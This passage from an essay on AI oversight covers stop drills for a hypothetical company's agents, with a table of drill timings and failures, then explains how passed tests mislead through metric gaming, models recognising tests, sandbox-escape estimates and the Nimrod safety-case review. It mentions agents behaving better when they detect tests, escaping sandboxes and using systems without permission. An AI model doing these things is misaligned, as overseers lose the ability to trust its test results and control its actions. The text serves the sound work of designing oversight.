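The company adds the name of the executive responsible for this arrangement and the date it takes effect. It also needs a time limit. For comparison, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising and gives staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). An hour could therefore pass before staff pause the activity, which would use up all the time available here. So the company sets a pass mark of 30 minutes, which leaves another 30 to begin restoring the orders.

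For the drill, an outside evaluator chooses a time without warning the engineer on call, then uses an agent's account to alter a dummy order. The clock runs from that change until all 12 copies have stopped, according to records that the agents cannot edit. The engineer must also explain what happened before anyone tells her that it was a drill.

| Minutes | Tuesday, 2 pm | Sunday, 3 am | Thursday, 11 am |
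|---|---|---|---|
| Alert arrives | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Engineer works out what happened | 9 | 28 | 8 |
| Engineer decides | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Every copy stops | 3 | 3 | One copy still running |
| **Total** | **18** | **44** | **More than 60** |
| **Result** | **Pass** | **Fail** | **Fail** |

The Sunday drill counts as a failure even though the orders were still recoverable. The engineer spent nine minutes trying to reach a manager whose permission she did not need, so the problem was at least partly institutional. On Thursday she did everything right, but the command did not reach a copy on an old test server. This failure was technical, and in ISO and IEC's terms the copy was in an out of control state.

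The company should choose the consequence of a failed drill beforehand. In this case, the agents may only draft changes, and a person has to release each one, until the company passes three drills in a row, including one at night. This slows the company somewhat, which gives managers a reason to fix the problem.

### What a passed test can miss

A failed drill is strong evidence that control is missing, but a pass is much weaker evidence that people have it. A team that fails one time in 20 has a 54% chance of passing 12 monthly drills in a row. Even a team that fails one time in five has a 7% chance. A regulator should therefore be quicker to restrict a system after a failure than to relax the rules after a series of passes.

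Companies will also try to score well without improving. A developer can make its building time look longer by starting the clock early, or its checking time look shorter by leaving difficult questions out of the review. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect this to begin as soon as the figures matter. They propose that an outside supervisor measure the times and keep the original records, and that an independent body define a complete review. This partly shifts the problem to whoever sets the standard. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi, and companies that help set their own standards may choose ones they can already meet.

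In a drill, somebody plants a fault that they know to be serious, whereas the signs at OpenAI in May and June were real but ambiguous, and staff had many other things to do. Evaluators could make drills more realistic by mixing old alerts, with their outcomes removed, in with ordinary ones. Some of the old alerts should be harmless, so that staff can't pass by stopping everything. The OpenAI alert of 27 June would make a good test for engineers at other companies who haven't heard of it.

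Models may also recognise tests and behave better in them. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 test runs without leaving its sandbox. If the runs are independent and representative, evaluators can be 95% confident that the true escape rate is below about 0.3%. If the agent recognised 600 of them as tests, only 400 are informative, and that upper limit rises to about 0.75%. It could be higher still if the runs the agent didn't recognise were unlike real work. OpenAI's proposal includes tracking whether models notice that they are being tested, which would help evaluators decide how many runs to discount. The stop drill is less vulnerable because it mainly tests the staff, the alert and the halt command. For the same reason, it can't show how an agent would respond to a real attempt to stop it.

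Paperwork can hide a lack of control. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had missed the dangers that probably caused the fire. Preparing it had become a matter of completing documents, and the review found that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

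Safety cases and completed forms can be useful even when they give people false confidence. The Nimrod's safety case, for example, gave investigators specific claims to check and showed them who had approved what. Requiring evidence that the people writing the documents can't produce by themselves, such as a drill result from an outside evaluator or a decision that changed after a challenge, is a better response to false confidence than abandoning the documents. Haddon-Cave recommended shorter safety cases that concentrate on the main risks, which would also help reviewers notice when an argument is empty.

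No drill can cover a harm that nobody has thought of. The invented company could pass its drill every month while its agents did something harmful that had nothing to do with customers' orders. It can reduce this problem by setting limits that don't depend on a particular harm, and could, for instance, test whether staff notice when agents use any system they don't have permission to use. Manheim and Homewood doubt that this kind of supervision will be enough for future autonomous systems whose risks nobody can identify in advance. If a developer can't find a method that addresses a serious risk, it should leave the first field of the form blank and explain why it still wants to run the system.
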